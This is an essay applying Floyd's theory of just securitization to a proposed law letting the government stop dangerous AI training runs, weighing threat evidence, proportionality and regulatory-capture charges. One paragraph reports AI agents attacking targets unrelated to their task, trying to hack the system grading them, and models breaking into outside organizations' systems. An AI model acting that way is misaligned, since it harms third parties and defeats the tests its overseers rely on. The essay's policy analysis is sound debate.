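Legislators can partly avoid this problem by passing a law before an emergency arises. They could take months to debate who may stop a dangerous AI project, on what evidence and with what right of appeal, and officials could then use the power within a day. Aviation regulators already use similar powers to ground unsafe aircraft.

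### Floyd's theory of just securitization

Floyd wanted a way to tell justified securitizations from unjustified ones. In *The Morality of Security* (2019), she asks whether a threat overrides all other moral concerns, and whether some things do not deserve protection. She took her method from the just war tradition, in which philosophers have argued for centuries about when and how a state may fight. She thinks securitization resembles war because both involve measures that would normally be wrong, and she thinks only a real threat can justify such measures.

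She sets five conditions for starting a securitization. The right-hand column applies them to a government order that stops a company from training a new AI model:

| Condition | What Floyd requires | Evidence needed to stop a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Just reason | An objective threat, with a sufficiently high probability, to the survival or essential character of something | Tests of earlier models, past incidents, forecasts of what the new model could do |
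| Just referent | The thing under threat meets basic human needs, or consists of human beings | A clear statement of whom the order protects |
| Right intention | The securitizing actor sincerely wants to protect what it says it is protecting | Officials' records, and whether they treat similar companies alike |
| Proportionality | The expected good is greater than the expected harm | Estimates of the danger avoided and of the benefits lost or delayed |
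| Chance of success | Securitization is more likely to work than less harmful alternatives | Comparisons with audits, waiting periods and other milder rules |

Floyd groups the first two conditions under "just cause", so shorter versions of her list have four items. If a securitization lacks a just cause, meeting the other conditions does not help justify it.

Meeting all five makes a securitization permissible, but officials may still choose not to begin one. Floyd also sets rules for how they must act if they do. Their measures must address only the threat that justified them, be effective while doing as little harm as possible, and respect certain human rights. Officials must end the securitization once the threat has gone, or immediately if it was unjust from the start.

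### Amodei's proposal

On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined a possible law that would require the companies building the most capable models to assess the risks of each new model, submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. He also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successors.

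Amodei's most drastic proposal would let the government block a model's release, or even its training, if it presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". In June he had asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Stopping a training run goes further because the model does not exist yet. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", and he still opposes a general pause.

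A published law with a fixed procedure for stopping a company's research might not be an emergency measure, since it resembles ordinary licensing. But Floyd's conditions are still a useful test, because stopping research before it has hurt anyone is severe, and officials may do it in haste or in secret, as the Commerce Department did when it restricted Fable and Mythos.

### Is the threat real enough?

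The best evidence for a just reason comes from AI models that broke into real systems during tests in 2026. In the July incident, as Amodei describes it, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. Anthropic disclosed four cases of its own between July and September. Its testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into outside organizations' systems. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt to hide what they had done.

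These incidents show that capable models sometimes pursue a task by means their developers did not want, and that test environments can fail to contain them. They are much weaker evidence of a threat to survival, because nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei connects the incidents to survival by forecasting that models will become more capable while remaining as hard to control. Someone could accept even his forecast of a hijacked internet and still deny that it meets Floyd's first condition. Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would be a disaster, but Covid-19 cost the world far more without threatening the survival of most states. Amodei answers that the damage would keep growing as models became more powerful.

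Floyd's list requires a "sufficiently high probability" but gives no number. One person may think a 1 per cent chance of extinction is easily enough to stop a training run, while another may require a chance above 50 per cent. An official would also have to judge a model that nobody has built yet, mostly from the behaviour of earlier ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable given the present state of risk assessment. He supports the power anyway, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work.

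The condition about the referent object is easier to meet. Floyd considers human beings worth protecting for their own sake, so an order that protects the public from a dangerous model qualifies. She would also allow people to defend a democratic political order that respects the needs of outsiders, but a technological lead is not a political order, so a measure to protect the American lead in AI probably would not qualify. This distinction matters because Amodei also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". If officials found a model too dangerous to train but let the company continue because China was catching up, they would no longer be protecting what the law was meant to protect.

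### Would stopping a run do more good than harm?

Amodei has more reason than most people to count delay as a harm, since he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year, or about 10 million every two months. If stopping one training run delayed medical progress by two months, and AI would have saved a tenth of the people who died in that time, roughly a million people would die because of the delay. Whether stopping the run is justified therefore depends heavily on the size of the danger.

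Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so the order would be expected to save as many lives as are lost because of it if it lowered the probability of extinction by one in 8,000. If it lowered the probability by one in 1,000, the expected number of lives saved would be eight times the number lost. At one in 100,000, it would be less than a twelfth of the number lost. Nobody can measure probabilities this small, so two careful people could use the same method and reach opposite conclusions. The calculation also leaves out future generations, which would strengthen the case for the order, and the risk that a government might abuse its power, which would weaken it.

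Floyd lets officials count only protection from the stated threat as a benefit of emergency measures, so they could not count the jobs that a delay might save.

She also requires securitization to work better than milder alternatives, and the disagreement over this condition is partly about China. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to make AI safer. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is somewhat more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international restraint, but fairly pessimistic about both.

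Forecasting models can help compare the options. Lifland estimates that Amodei's 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement. The 14-day version that Anthropic has adopted for itself would delay it by about two weeks. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, and he does not give a similar figure for blocking individual runs. He would prefer to cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research, partly because officials would not have to judge how dangerous each model is.

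### "Regulatory capture"

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the government to write rules that serve the industry's interests. In remarks quoted by VandeHei and Allen, he argued that audits and risk assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially if they sell a single family of models, but that these costs would crush companies that make many small custom models.

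In October, Sacks had made a more specific complaint about a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks expected this threshold to catch most of Silicon Valley eventually, as computing became cheaper, but said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. Investors did not seem to think Amodei's November announcements would hurt Anthropic. Its shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

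There is also evidence against the charge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei arguing that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying the federal law should not protect a company that carelessly causes harm. A company that wanted to protect itself would probably ask Congress to override stricter state laws and shield it from lawsuits. The power to stop a training run would also mainly affect the largest developers, including Anthropic.

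Anthropic has already accepted some delays. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that it also delayed the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks. But Lifland calculates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime.

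Others criticize Amodei for asking too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares him to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he should stop. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative National Review, Terry (2026) writes that the proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". This overlooks OpenAI, whose leaders called for limits on the same day. Their support doesn't answer Sacks's objection, though, since OpenAI could also afford the fixed costs.

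### What can intention settle?

Floyd's condition of right intention applies to whoever securitizes, which under Amodei's law would be the government agency that issued the order. Amodei is only making what Floyd calls a securitizing request. His hope of profiting from the law would not make the agency's order unjust if officials sincerely tried to protect the public. But if they stopped a company's training run to punish it for its politics, the order would be unjust even if Amodei had proposed the law for good reasons.

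Most of Sacks's argument therefore concerns proportionality. The cost to small companies is a harm whether or not anyone at Anthropic intends it, and legislators can reduce it by raising the threshold or exempting companies that only adapt existing models. An exemption has a drawback, however, because safety advocates also worry about smaller models that people can download and modify, as VandeHei and Allen note.

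A company's intentions still matter as evidence. Officials would depend heavily on information from the companies, and have good reason to check it more carefully when a company stands to gain. Motives are usually mixed, so cases where a company's warnings conflict with its interests are the most informative. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when this goes against its own interests. A better test would be whether Anthropic still wanted the government to have this power after officials had used it on Anthropic and let a competitor continue.

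An official who stopped a harmless model out of sincere fear would meet Floyd's condition of right intention but fail her condition that the threat be real. Self-serving securitizations are unjust under her moral theory, even when they are successful by her descriptive test, but meeting the intention condition doesn't show whether the danger exists.

### From permission to duty

Floyd's 2019 work left out just war theory's rule that force must be the last resort. She explains why in *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, a chapter of her book *The Duty to Secure* (2024). Officials may securitize when they expect it to work better than milder measures, but they are obliged to do so only if they have tried feasible milder measures and those have failed. Until then, she thinks, they lack the certainty that would outweigh the value of letting them choose how to respond. Trying milder measures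 first may also reduce the threat, which would leave more money and staff for other dangers.

On this view, the US government had no duty at the end of 2026 to stop training runs. In late September the leading companies had signed a voluntary accord on policing themselves, but Congress had not tried compulsory audits, outside evaluators or waiting periods. Floyd argues that a duty to securitize depends on an earlier duty to put concrete, ordinary measures in place. If the threat is real, her theory therefore gives legislators who reject emergency powers a reason to pass the milder parts of Amodei's plan.

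Floyd makes an exception when there is no time to try milder measures first. A government that sees ballistic missiles approaching must try to shoot them down, because it is too late for diplomacy. People who expect an AI system to escape control irreversibly could argue that AI is similar, since a milder measure that failed once might leave nobody able to try another. But a government can track a missile and knows what it will do, whereas experts still disagree about what the next AI model will be able to do. Floyd accepts that modelling can sometimes replace experiment, and gives vaccine research as an example. Forecasts of AI progress have a much shorter record than vaccine research, so they are a weaker basis for claiming that a government has no other choice.
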